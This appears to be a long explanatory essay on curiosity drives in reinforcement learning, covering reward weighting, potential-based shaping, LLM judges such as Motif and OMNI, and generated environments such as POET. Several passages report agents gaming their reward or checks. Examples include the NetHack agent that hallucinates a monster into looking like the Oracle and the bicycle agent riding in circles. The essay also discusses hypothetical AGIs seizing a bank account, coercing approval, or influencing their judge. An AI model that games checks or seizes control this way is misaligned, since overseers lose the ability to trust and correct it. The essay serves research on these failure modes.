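A designer who can't find a drive that produces the right content can reward that content directly and use curiosity only to help the agent find it. This is the usual way to use an intrinsic drive. At each step the agent receives the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic one:

r = r_E + βr_I

How well this works depends on β, the weight on curiosity, and the right weight depends on facts about the environment that the designer may not know.

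### One robot, three weights

Suppose a robot spends each day either watching a television that shows random images or walking down a corridor to a room. Each walk uses energy, which reduces its extrinsic reward by 2 points. The room contains a new parcel worth 12 points every day, but the robot can't know this until its first visit. A day of television always earns 4 units of intrinsic reward, because the images never become predictable. The first walk earns 10 units for novelty, and later walks earn none.

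The table shows the total reward the robot expects from each choice.

| Weight β | Before it finds the parcel: television / walk | After it finds the parcel: television / walk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 / −1 | – | Watches television and never finds the parcel |
| 1 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 10 | Finds the parcel and fetches one every day |
| 3 | 12 / 28 | 12 / 10 | Finds the parcel, then goes back to the television |

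Any weight between a third and 2.5 works here, but a designer would need to know all the numbers to calculate that range. In some environments no weight works. For example, if the first walk earned only 3 units for novelty, the robot would prefer the television whatever the weight.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried several weights on curiosity in a selection of Atari games and found none that helped consistently. When the curiosity and game rewards were about equal in size, curiosity greatly improved scores in James Bond but lowered them in Yars' Revenge. The pattern was also hard to predict, as agents did better in James Bond with a high weight on curiosity than with a low one, even though researchers regard it as a game that needs little exploration.

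Many researchers had tuned their curiosity bonuses on a single game, Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. In *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) tested whether the bonuses also helped in other games. Using the same learning agent throughout, they compared four bonuses, each tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, with occasional random action. On that game, three of the bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than random action. On six other games with rare rewards, the bonuses had no visible advantage, and in one of them, Gravitar, random action did significantly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others.

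Taïga and colleagues then retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, and separately trained agents for five times as long. Neither change altered the overall result. The team suggests that their agent's learning algorithm, which was more advanced than those in earlier studies, may already have done some of what the bonuses were meant to do. Another likely reason is that seeking novelty helps only when it also leads to points, as was the case in the games played without a score.

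### Which extra rewards are harmless

A badly chosen extra reward can change an agent's best strategy. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) cite the example of a simulated bicycle rider that earned reward for moving towards a goal. Instead of reaching the goal, it learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward each time it headed the right way.

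In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward never causes this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount factor γ is 1, the potential works like height. An agent that climbs from height 2 to height 5 earns 3, and loses 3 if it comes back down. The bicycle would earn nothing by riding in circles, because each circle ends at the height where it began.

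When the extra rewards are summed over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. The same happens when the discount factor γ is below 1, except that the final potential is discounted. The agent can't change where it started, and the designer can set the final potential to zero. The extra rewards then add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so whichever behaviour was best without them is still best with them.

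An ordinary curiosity bonus doesn't cancel in this way. An agent receives the bonus for entering a new room and loses none of it when it leaves. The bonus also depends on the agent's history, such as how often it has visited the room, while the potential in the 1999 theorem depends only on the state.

Forbes and colleagues show in a small grid world that an exploration bonus can give an agent a reason to delay reaching its goal. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. In one version it also earns a bonus of 0.02/n the nth time it occupies a given square. With a discount factor of 0.995, reaching the goal one step later lowers its discounted value by about 0.005 points. Staying on a new square for a second step earns 0.01, so the agent gets more reward by turning left and right on the spot before moving on, which they call "procrastinating".

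### Fading the bonus or taking it back

One remedy is to reduce the weight to zero during training. In the parcel example, a designer could start with a weight of 3 and lower it once the robot had found the parcel. This is hard to time, because in a larger building the weight might reach zero before the robot had found the right room, and the robot would then get no reward for continuing to search.

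Forbes and colleagues developed potential-based intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent curiosity bonuses throughout training but subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, at the last step of each attempt. They prove that this doesn't change which behaviour is best, provided that the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent will do later. That condition rules out most empowerment rewards, which measure what an agent could do next.

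In the parcel example with a weight of 3, the robot would earn 12 from a day of television and then lose it, while it would still earn 10 for fetching the parcel. It should therefore fetch the parcel. But it would also earn 30 for the novelty of the first walk and then lose it, leaving only the energy penalty of 2. A robot that understood this from the start, and didn't know about the parcel, would never take the walk.

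The method therefore works only until the agent learns that its bonuses are worthless. Forbes and colleagues say that the method subtracts the bonuses late to make this hard for the agent to discover. They found that in simple settings an agent may discover it too soon and start ignoring the bonuses before it has mastered the task.

They also tried giving each bonus and then taking it back ten steps later. The table gives results from the key-and-door world, where an attempt ended after 640 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal. "Averaged" means the method also reduced each bonus by the average bonus since training began, so that the agent didn't face one huge loss at the end.

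| Reward | Average length of an attempt after training, in steps |
|---|---|
| Goal only | 635 |
| Goal plus ordinary bonus | 61 |
| Bonus taken back at the end | 636 |
| Bonus taken back at the end, averaged | 52 |
| Bonus taken back after ten steps, averaged | 37 |

Without a bonus, the agent almost never reached the goal. With the ordinary bonus it did, but it took over 20 more steps than the best agents. The agent in the third row failed to learn the best behaviour for its reward, even though that behaviour was the same as for the goal alone. The theorem covers what would be best for an agent to do, but training may not get it there.

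Whether the agent needed a bonus also depended on the discount factor. When Forbes and colleagues lowered it to 0.99, the agent with no bonus learned to reach the goal in about 36 steps. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) cites another study in similar grid worlds, in which a correction of this kind reduced some of the ways agents exploited their bonuses.

Chen and colleagues instead adjust the balance during training. They train two policies, one on the mixture of curiosity and extrinsic reward and one on extrinsic reward alone. Ideally the mixed policy would earn the maximum possible extrinsic reward, but nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the method uses the purely extrinsic policy as a guide. It gives extrinsic reward more weight when the mixed policy earns less of it than the extrinsic policy does, and gives curiosity more weight when the mixed policy earns more.

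Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games and estimated how likely each method was to outscore training on the game score alone. With a fixed weight on curiosity, the probability was 0.49, so curiosity gave no consistent advantage. With an automatically adjusted weight, it was 0.65. Automatic adjustment also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a weight that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games the extrinsic reward came to matter more as training went on, but in some, such as Carnival, the agent benefited from more exploration near the end. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus.

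### Teaching language models to reason

Researchers now use similar mixtures to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and the model gets a reward if the answer is correct. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few approaches and stop trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a bonus for answers that were surprising to the model that wrote them. They first tried counting how often the model had produced each kind of answer, but their method put most answers into the same few categories. They then used a bonus B, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it went on to write. The total reward is

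r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α sets the scale of the bonus, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r. If a wrong answer scores −1, κ is 2 and ω is 1, the bonus can add at most 0.5, however improbable the answer, so the total stays below zero. Without this limit, the model could earn reward by writing improbable nonsense.

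On four sets of mathematics problems, the bonus raised a small model's average score from 48.2 to 50.6 percent, but only when Dai and colleagues reduced the bonus's weight during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2 percent. The best schedule kept the weight high early on and then cut it abruptly.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because a confident mistake earned a smaller bonus than a hesitant one and so received a larger penalty overall. In ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both.

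Later researchers have changed what counts as new. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent for returning to states it has already seen. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for answers whose internal representations differ from those of the model's other answers. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), only correct answers can earn a bonus, and a frozen copy of the model measures how surprising they are, so that the standard of novelty doesn't shift as the model learns.

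A bonus doesn't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that searched documents to answer questions. One version earned a bonus, again with a weight of 0.1, for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The version rewarded only for correct answers extended its abilities further. The comparison is imperfect because a hardware problem stopped the bonus version's training after 700 of 1,000 steps. But the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a novelty bonus to add.

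*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports a more serious problem. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made a model's solutions more varied, but the model did worse on tests of general knowledge than before this training. Neither the reward for correctness on the training problems nor the novelty bonus depended on retaining that knowledge, so a model "could forget most of Wikipedia and still achieve high reward".

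The proposed solution is to train two models. An explorer receives the novelty bonus and produces many solutions, and a filter removes the wrong ones. A student, which never receives the bonus, learns from the rest and then trains for correctness alone. The filter lets the designer choose which of the explorer's discoveries reach the student. It checks whether a solution succeeded, but a designer could in principle add other checks.

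### Alice's bank balance

All these methods are meant to keep curiosity from interfering with the extrinsic reward. They assume that this reward describes what the designer wants.

Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell also disagreed about combining curiosity with an extrinsic reward. Byrnes imagines a developer, Alice, who wants an AGI to make her as much money as possible. She rewards it for satisfying its curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. He argues that developers want a powerful agent that is trying to do something in particular, and that an obvious way to get one is to include that goal in the reward function.

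Cannell agrees that intrinsic motivation should never be an AI's only motivation, but he expects Alice's mixture to end in disaster. Once the AGI was more capable than people, its best way to increase the balance would probably involve taking control of the account, and it would no longer need Alice. Byrnes accepts this but thinks there is a good chance somebody would try the mixture anyway.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much the bank balance would influence the AGI's goals. Cannell thinks intrinsic motivation explains most human behaviour and would explain most of this AGI's too. He expects that attempts to aim a powerful AI at a particular goal will usually produce one that is weak or that simply seeks power. A bank balance is an easier target than most, because the AI can observe it directly. Byrnes thinks developers could in principle give an AGI a goal no human has ever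 had, such as filling the universe with solar cells, especially if they didn't know what they were doing.

On Byrnes's view, the extrinsic reward can aim an AGI, and the danger is that Alice has aimed hers at the wrong thing, while Cannell's view implies that the reward may hardly aim the AGI at all. The Atari results show that curiosity can overwhelm an extrinsic reward and that designers can often correct the balance. But those agents could not take control of the scoreboard, so the results don't establish what a much more capable agent would do.

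Cancelling out the curiosity bonuses wouldn't save Alice. If her AGI later lost all the reward it had gained from curiosity, its best behaviour would be whatever increased the bank balance most, with or without her consent. It would therefore pursue the goal she mistakenly gave it more single-mindedly.

More training could also make things worse. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that learning keeps bringing an agent's desires closer to its reward function, including the errors in it. If the reward depends partly on people's approval, for example, the agent could force them to approve by kidnapping their families. A curious agent might find such errors sooner because it tries more things. Byrnes considers letting an AGI keep learning facts while developers stop or limit changes to its desires. This could prevent it from learning to want the exploit, but its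 desires might then fail to extend sensibly to ideas and situations it meets later.

### Exploring without a curiosity drive

Alice could remove the curiosity reward and reward the agent only for increases in her bank balance. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares gives a reason to think a capable AGI would still explore. People use "curiosity" to mean a pleasure they value for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave them, or useful behaviour such as investigating a surprise until they understand it. He argues that an AI needs the behaviour to do anything difficult, but could work out that investigating is useful without having the drive or the pleasure. Similarly, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee after being run over.

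One reader goes further and argues that agents will learn to explore from ordinary reward whenever exploring increases that reward. A large group of AIs that share their experience might not need individual curiosity. Each could keep acting on a different theory about the world, and the whole group would learn from whichever succeeded.

Another reader objects that a superintelligent AI might be able to plan its exploration, but it has to become superintelligent first. Curiosity gives a learner more frequent rewards and lets it improve through play, so this reader expects powerful AIs to be curious unless developers try to prevent it.

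The experiments partly support each reader. In the key-and-door world with the higher discount factor, the agent without a bonus almost never reached the goal, and it presumably could not plan to explore. But Taïga and colleagues found that occasional random actions usually worked as well as curiosity, and the document-searching agent did well without a bonus because it started with so many strategies. A curiosity drive may therefore matter most for agents that start with little knowledge and rarely earn a reward.

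If Soares is right, an extrinsic reward could eventually direct a capable agent's exploration as well as its other behaviour. Alice's AGI would have no reason to spend years studying the shapes of clouds unless it could make money from them, but it would have reason to study banking, computer security and how to persuade people, although Alice never chose those subjects.

### What else the agent learns

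Mixing in an extrinsic reward aims an agent's behaviour only as well as that reward describes what the designer wants, and even a well-chosen reward leaves much of the agent's knowledge undetermined. Two robots may get the same reward for fetching a parcel by the same route, although one has explored the whole building and the other only the corridor. The first may also have learned to open a locked cupboard along the way. Setting the weight on curiosity to zero would end its reward for opening new cupboards, but wouldn't by itself remove the skill. The mixture also doesn't protect useful knowledge that goes unrewarded, as the language model's loss of general knowledge shows.

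Goals are harder to check, since a robot that fetches a parcel every day might want to deliver parcels or only to visit that room. The shaping theorem doesn't help here, because it concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, not what a partly trained agent has come to value. Forbes and colleagues warn that subtracting all the bonuses at the end of an attempt can temporarily teach an agent that places it reaches late are bad and places near the start are good. Their proof implies that these associations give no lasting advantage, and they expect enough further training to remove them, but an agent whose training stopped too early could keep them.

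## Can curiosity be pointed at what people care about?

Designers can direct an agent's curiosity by building subject matter into the drive itself, whereas a reward for fetching parcels doesn't direct what a robot is curious about along the way. The agent still seeks what is new or learnable, but only or mainly among things people consider worthwhile, so the drive is no longer content-neutral. A user can name the subject, or the designer can use a language model trained on human writing to judge what people would find worthwhile.

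### Purposes, desires and goals

Most curious robots have worked in simple laboratories, where there is so little to learn that their skills will probably match whatever a user later asks for. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) warn that this will not hold in ordinary homes and workplaces, where a robot could spend all its time on things nobody needs, search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. They propose giving the robot a purpose, an idea they later developed in *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*.

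A purpose is something a person wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot needs an internal representation of the purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues first called this representation a desire and later a robot purpose. The purpose and the desire are both general, so in a particular kitchen the robot has to turn the desire into a goal, a state of that kitchen that would satisfy it. The goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

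In symbols, the robot's goal in a given kitchen is the set

G = {o : f(o) ∈ P}

Here o is something the robot could observe in that kitchen, f translates the observation into general terms, and P is the set of general descriptions that satisfy the desire. For example, f might translate a view of bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case into "each container holds one kind of fruit", which is in P. It would translate a view of both fruits in the basket into a description outside P. The person has a similar translation, and the robot is aligned with the person when both translations pick out the same states.

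If the robot interprets the purpose as keeping every container full, it has the wrong desire and will do the wrong thing in every kitchen. This is a failure of alignment. If it has the right desire but mistakes a pineapple for a houseplant and leaves it on the counter, the failure is in grounding, the step from a general desire to a goal in a particular place. That mistake affects only kitchens with pineapples.

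Needs are desires that designers build into a robot, and missions are desires that the robot learns. Keeping the battery charged is a need. So is collecting pictures of fruit to learn to recognise it, which amounts to curiosity about a particular subject. Sorting fruit would usually be a mission. Learning a mission still depends on something built in, such as a need to find out what users want.

A robot could learn a mission from words or from examples. Words are ambiguous: "fruit", for example, may or may not include tomatoes. Examples take users' time, and the robot has to generalise from only a few. The framework also allows purposes with negative value, for outcomes the robot should avoid, so a user might approve a basket of bananas and reject a crushed one.

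Approved and rejected examples could guide skill discovery, in which an agent learns varied behaviours without assigned tasks. The agent would earn reward for behaviours that differ from one another but resemble the approved examples, and lose reward for behaviours that resemble the rejected ones. A robot that had seen only bananas might still conclude that the purpose applied only to bananas.

Some purposes leave more room for curiosity than others. If a user wants tonight's shopping put away, the robot needs to reach only one suitable arrangement. But a user who will give instructions later wants the robot to be able to produce any arrangement of fruit on request. In that case, Baldassarre and colleagues measure success by the robot's average ability over every state that fits the purpose. Without a purpose, the average would cover every task the environment allows. The purpose limits the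 range of tasks, and the robot can use its curiosity to choose what to practise within that range.

A robot with several desires also has to balance them. One method multiplies the value of each desire in a situation by a priority and adds the results. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot that should visit a person during the day and keep its battery charged. The user gives visiting a priority of 10, while charging has a built-in priority of 2, and the robot risks running out of power. If, for example, a visit is worth 1 and charging a nearly empty battery is worth 3, visiting scores 10 and charging scores 6. If the user lowers the priority of visiting to 5, charging scores higher, 6 to 5. After the robot disturbs someone who is asleep, the user also gives night visits a negative value.

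### A robot with instructions to study blue objects

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of this framework on a simulated robot arm. The arm stood on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user gave it a purpose aloud, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects", and the system then worked as follows:

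1. Software turned the speech into text.
2. A vision model listed the objects on the table and their positions.
3. A language model picked out the objects that were relevant to the purpose.
4. The arm started near one of those objects.
5. The arm explored for a reward with three equally weighted parts. One was for novelty, which the system measured by how much several predictors disagreed about what would happen next. Another was for having the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the last was for raising that object by at least 5 centimetres.

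The robot explored without knowing which tasks it would face. The researchers then tested it on 24 goals, each shown as a picture. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight involved pushing one, and eight involved picking one up and putting it in a box. The cube goals were split equally between the blue and green cubes, and the red cube was only a distraction.

They compared this robot with two others that had no purpose. One explored only for novelty. The other, their own reconstruction of an existing system, started near objects and was rewarded for changing its surroundings. The robot with a purpose did better than both on goals involving the relevant cube. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the cube that was irrelevant to its purpose, and about as well on postures.

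Nothing in the reward referred to pushing or boxes, so the robot discovered those skills itself, although rewarding lifting strongly steers it towards putting things in boxes. The experiment was small, with three training runs for most conditions, and it did not separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of starting beside the right cube. A language model also needs little judgement to work out which cube is a blue object.

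### Language models as judges

A user who asks for blue objects already knows what the robot should learn about, but often nobody can list the worthwhile subjects in advance. In those cases, researchers have used large language models in place of human judgement, because the models are trained on vast amounts of text in which people discuss what is useful, interesting or dull.

**ELLM** rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tried it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. At each step, a program describes in words what the agent can see, and the language model suggests what to do next, such as chopping down a tree. After the agent acts, a program describes what happened. A second language model measures how similar that description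 is to each suggestion, and the agent's reward is

r = the highest similarity, if it is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

If the threshold T were 0.8 and the closest suggestion scored 0.95, the agent would get a reward of 0.95. If the closest scored 0.7, it would get nothing. The agent is rewarded for each goal only once per episode, so it still has a reason to look for new things to do.

Du and colleagues changed the game to let agents attempt many pointless actions, such as drinking a tree. Agents with the ELLM reward unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than 3 for agents that sought only novelty. An agent with a hand-coded reward for sensible, achievable goals unlocked 9.

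**Motif** learns a reward function from a language model's preferences. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used it in NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The game occasionally displays messages about events, such as the opening of a door. The method has three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 2, reads pairs of messages from earlier games and picks the better event in each pair, or neither.
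2. Training produces a function r that gives every message a score and predicts the language model's choices.
3. A new agent plays the game and earns reward according to the scores of the messages it receives. The reward for a message shrinks each time it reappears in an episode, and messages with low scores earn nothing.

The formula that connects the scores to the choices is

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

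If message a scores 2 and message b scores 0, for example, the predicted chance that the language model prefers a is 88 percent.

An agent trained only on the Motif reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score rushed down into the dungeon before it was strong enough. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer.

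Klissarov and colleagues could also redirect the agent by adding a sentence to the language model's instructions. When the instructions stated a preference for gold, the agent collected 106 percent more of it than with instructions that gave no information about the game. With a preference for combat, it killed 150 percent more monsters. A preference for going down the dungeon had a smaller effect, 17 percent. The designer can partly inspect such a drive by reading the messages it scores highest. For the descending agent, these included "The door resists!" and "You can see again.", neither of which mentions stairs.

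*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) filters the tasks an agent practises without changing its reward. It builds on a drive for learning progress, which Zhang and colleagues argue can keep an agent busy forever with trivial variations, such as rearranging silverware. The method first weights each task by the agent's recent progress on it. A language model then reads a list of what the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. The method multiplies the weights of the tasks predicted to be boring by 0.001.

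In Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood rather than one, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. If all the interesting and boring tasks offered equal progress, an agent driven by learning progress would spend 14 percent of its practice on the interesting ones. With a perfect filter, the share would be over 99 percent. The table shows how many tasks agents learned to complete at least a fifth of the time. BabyAI is a simple world of rooms, doors and coloured objects.

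| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The language model's filter worked almost as well as one that used the researchers' own answers. But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and most people would easily see that collecting five pieces of wood is much like collecting four. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), deals with a less clear-cut case, in which a language model invents the tasks. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether the new task is interestingly different.

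All these results count against the claim that designers of curious agents control only how the agents learn. But the designers gained control over what the agents learned by adding content to the drive. In the robot experiment, novelty alone did not lead the arm to master the blue cube, and in Crafter, learning progress alone did not separate the interesting tasks from the rest.

### Can the agent fool the judge?

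In NetHack, an agent learned to succeed at its task without doing what anyone wanted. The task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward and a reward for finding the Oracle, the agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Nobody had made progress on this task before without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

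The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster that contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. It then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

The agent had fooled this check, not the language model. But the language model's preferences had helped by teaching the agent to survive long enough to use the trick. An agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that work well separately can produce bad behaviour together.

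Rewording the language model's instructions, without substantially changing their meaning, led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. A designer could therefore accidentally prevent or cause the trick through a seemingly unimportant choice of words. This means the method helps a designer aim an agent more than it helps them predict what the agent will do.

The descriptions a judge relies on are another weak point. In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues generated these with a program that had perfect information about the game. When they replaced it with a model that had learned to describe events from examples, its descriptions often included achievements that had not happened, and the agents earned reward for them. Performance fell but remained fairly good.

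The judge can also be wrong without being tricked. In Crafter, about 16 percent of the goals that ELLM's language model suggested made no practical sense, but these made up 32 percent of the goals for which agents earned reward. The agents were not necessarily targeting the judge's mistakes, since the pointless goals may have been easier to reach.

Motif's agents couldn't influence Llama 2's judgments, because it had finished comparing messages before they started to play. A model that kept judging during play could correct mistakes like the hallucination trick, but a capable agent could then try to influence it. Byrnes's objection to rewards based on visible behaviour also applies, since a model that judges from descriptions of events will treat a lie it can't detect as honesty.

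### Would the judge recognise something new?

A language model learns what people found interesting in the past, so it could be a poor guide to discoveries that nobody has made yet. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this in mathematics, where we can see which results people single out.

One test used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Some of its theorems stand out because contributors marked them as main results, or because they have names or appear on lists of important theorems. The test paired each standout theorem with an ordinary one from the same field. A language model that saw only the statements rated the standout theorem higher in 76 to 81 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. A simple formula based on features such as proof length did slightly better, and combining the two did best.

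The language model was not just remembering famous papers. On another test, where it picked out the results that authors mentioned in their introductions, it did at least as well on papers that appeared after its release as on older ones. It was worse at predicting which results other mathematicians would use. When Gangloff paired a result that later papers cited with an uncited result from the same paper, the model ranked the cited one higher only 59 percent of the time.

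The language model did little better than guessing on definitions, at 55 percent. How much later work used a definition was a better guide, at 68 percent, but an agent that has just invented a definition can't know how much it will be used. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. The model also had trouble with small differences. It ranked a real theorem above duller variants of it 45 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a random choice.

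The main judge was an open model from 2024, so a current one might do better. But a better model may not solve the problem with definitions if much of their value depends on what people later build with them. This matters for curious agents because the value of new concepts and tools also often depends on what is later built with them, and these are the discoveries most likely to change what an agent can learn next.

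*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) raises a broader objection to OMNI. What helps a person make progress may not help an artificial learner, and an agent learning without limit would need to spot opportunities in areas where people have no intuitions. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on people, counting something as interesting if it expands what the agent can do by combining its own skills. An agent with this standard might recognise a valuable new tool that a model of human taste would miss. But the standard is content-neutral, so the designer could no longer aim the agent at what people care about.

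People also differ in what they care about, although in mathematics they differ less than one might expect. Gangloff found that a single set of preferences captured 91 to 99 percent of what could be predicted about the choices of people who contribute to Mathlib, compile lists or name theorems. What people care about may be less clear in household tasks. Du and colleagues compared a language model's judgments about where objects belong in a house with those of a group of people. The model sometimes disagreed with them but still gave reasonable answers, such as putting a vase on the living room table.

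### What focus costs

Exploration takes time, so an agent that concentrates on one subject may learn less about others. Suppose a robot has 90 hours to explore and needs 50 hours of practice with a cube before it can put that cube in a box. If it divides its time equally among three cubes, it spends 30 hours on each and can't put any of them in a box. If it spends all its time on the blue cube, it can put that one in a box after 50 hours, but it never learns to do this with the red or green one.

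This may be why the robot with a purpose learned to put its cube in a box while the other robots did not. It did worse with the irrelevant cube, so practice with one cube did not carry over fully to the other cubes. If a user asked for blue objects and later needed a green one moved, a robot with no purpose would have been more useful, at least for simpler tasks.

In Crafter, focusing on interesting tasks did not reduce the range of what agents learned. OMNI's agents learned more interesting tasks than agents driven only by learning progress. They also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46. This is probably because the interesting tasks depend on one another. An agent that practises making tools has to collect wood and stone repeatedly, so it learns to collect them in quantity. Focus therefore narrows learning less when the chosen subject exercises skills that are useful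 elsewhere.

The same results show that steering an agent toward some tasks doesn't stop it from learning others. The filter made agents a thousand times less likely to practise a task that the language model labelled boring, yet they still learned about three-quarters of those tasks. If the tasks had been dangerous, the filter would have failed to keep agents from learning them. A designer would need something more to exclude such tasks, such as the negative purposes in the framework of Baldassarre and colleagues, but the experiment with the cubes did not test these.

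None of these experiments established what the agents came to want, either. A robot rewarded for lifting blue cubes might keep lifting them when the user needs them left in place.

Focus can also make an agent miss things that the judge never suggests, and this loss is harder to measure. In Crafter, ELLM's language model never proposed making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning an important skill. One remedy they suggest is combining the language model's suggestions with an ordinary novelty reward. Gangloff similarly suggests that an agent could keep a new definition provisionally and see whether it proves useful.

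Both proposals set aside some exploration that doesn't need the judge's approval. A designer can choose how much of this exploration to allow, but not what the agent will find. An agent that follows novelty alone for a tenth of its time might discover the pickaxe that the language model overlooked, or how to open the lock on its door.

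## How far does the environment decide what is learned?

An agent that explores freely will never learn to open a lock if no door in its environment has one. A designer can therefore influence what a curious agent learns by choosing its environment, without changing its drive. Natural selection could not choose the environment, since it acted on animals wherever they lived. Even Ev, who picked Africa for her tests, could not control what people would later build there.

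### The argument from available options

A content-neutral drive does not specify what to learn, so the subject matter must come from what the agent can reach. Whoever chooses the agent's options therefore limits what it can learn, even if the agent selects freely among them.

A designer can also influence the order in which an agent learns things by making some of them harder. Suppose a room contains a chess set and a stiff lock, and the agent starts with 40 wrong predictions out of 100 about each. A round of practice halves its errors at chess but removes only a tenth of its errors on the lock. An agent with a learning-progress drive would earn 20 from chess or 4 from the lock, so it practises chess. The next rounds of chess would earn it 10, 5 and 2.5, so after three rounds it switches to the lock. Making the lock stiffer only delays the lock-picking, and the designer would have to remove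 the lock to prevent it.

Commercial video games are good evidence that the environment shapes what agents learn. Curious agents raised their scores in many of these games because the makers had put new levels, rooms and enemies along the path to winning. The makers did this to keep human players interested, but it also steered the agents toward winning.

A house is much harder to arrange this way, which is why Baldassarre and colleagues distrust success in simple laboratories. If a laboratory table offers 10 skills and a robot learns 8 of them, it can meet 80% of requests chosen at random. If a house offers 10,000 skills, a robot that learns 800, a hundred times as many, can meet only 8%. Choosing the house as the robot's environment therefore does little to narrow down which skills it will learn.

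### Programs that generate obstacle courses

Building a rich environment by hand takes a long time, so researchers have written programs that generate environments as the agent learns. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used one to train simulated two-legged walkers. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with flat ground and an untrained walker.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
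3. When a walker does well, the program copies its course with random changes, such as a wider gap.
4. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it favours courses unlike the earlier ones.
5. From time to time it tries each walker on the other courses, and a walker that beats the current one takes its place.

The fourth step resembles a content-neutral drive, but it belongs to the program that makes the courses. The walkers themselves earn an extrinsic reward for moving forward without falling. Wang and colleagues also decided what a course could contain. The program could change only the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground, each up to a fixed maximum, so they could be sure that POET would produce walkers and no other kind of agent.

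POET's designers could not have planned the route by which its walkers learned. They took three difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers on those courses alone. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best new walkers scored 18, 40 and 14. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. POET's walkers had first learned on other courses, and nobody knew beforehand which of those would help.

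Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, found that the original POET stopped making progress after about 20,000 rounds because stumps, gaps and steps allow only a limited variety of courses. They replaced this fixed list of obstacles with a small neural network that sets the height of the ground at every point and can in theory produce any landscape. They also counted a course as new if the walkers ranked differently on it than on earlier courses. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised might come last on flat ground but first among high stumps. The improved system was still producing new courses, and walkers that could cross them, after 60,000 rounds.

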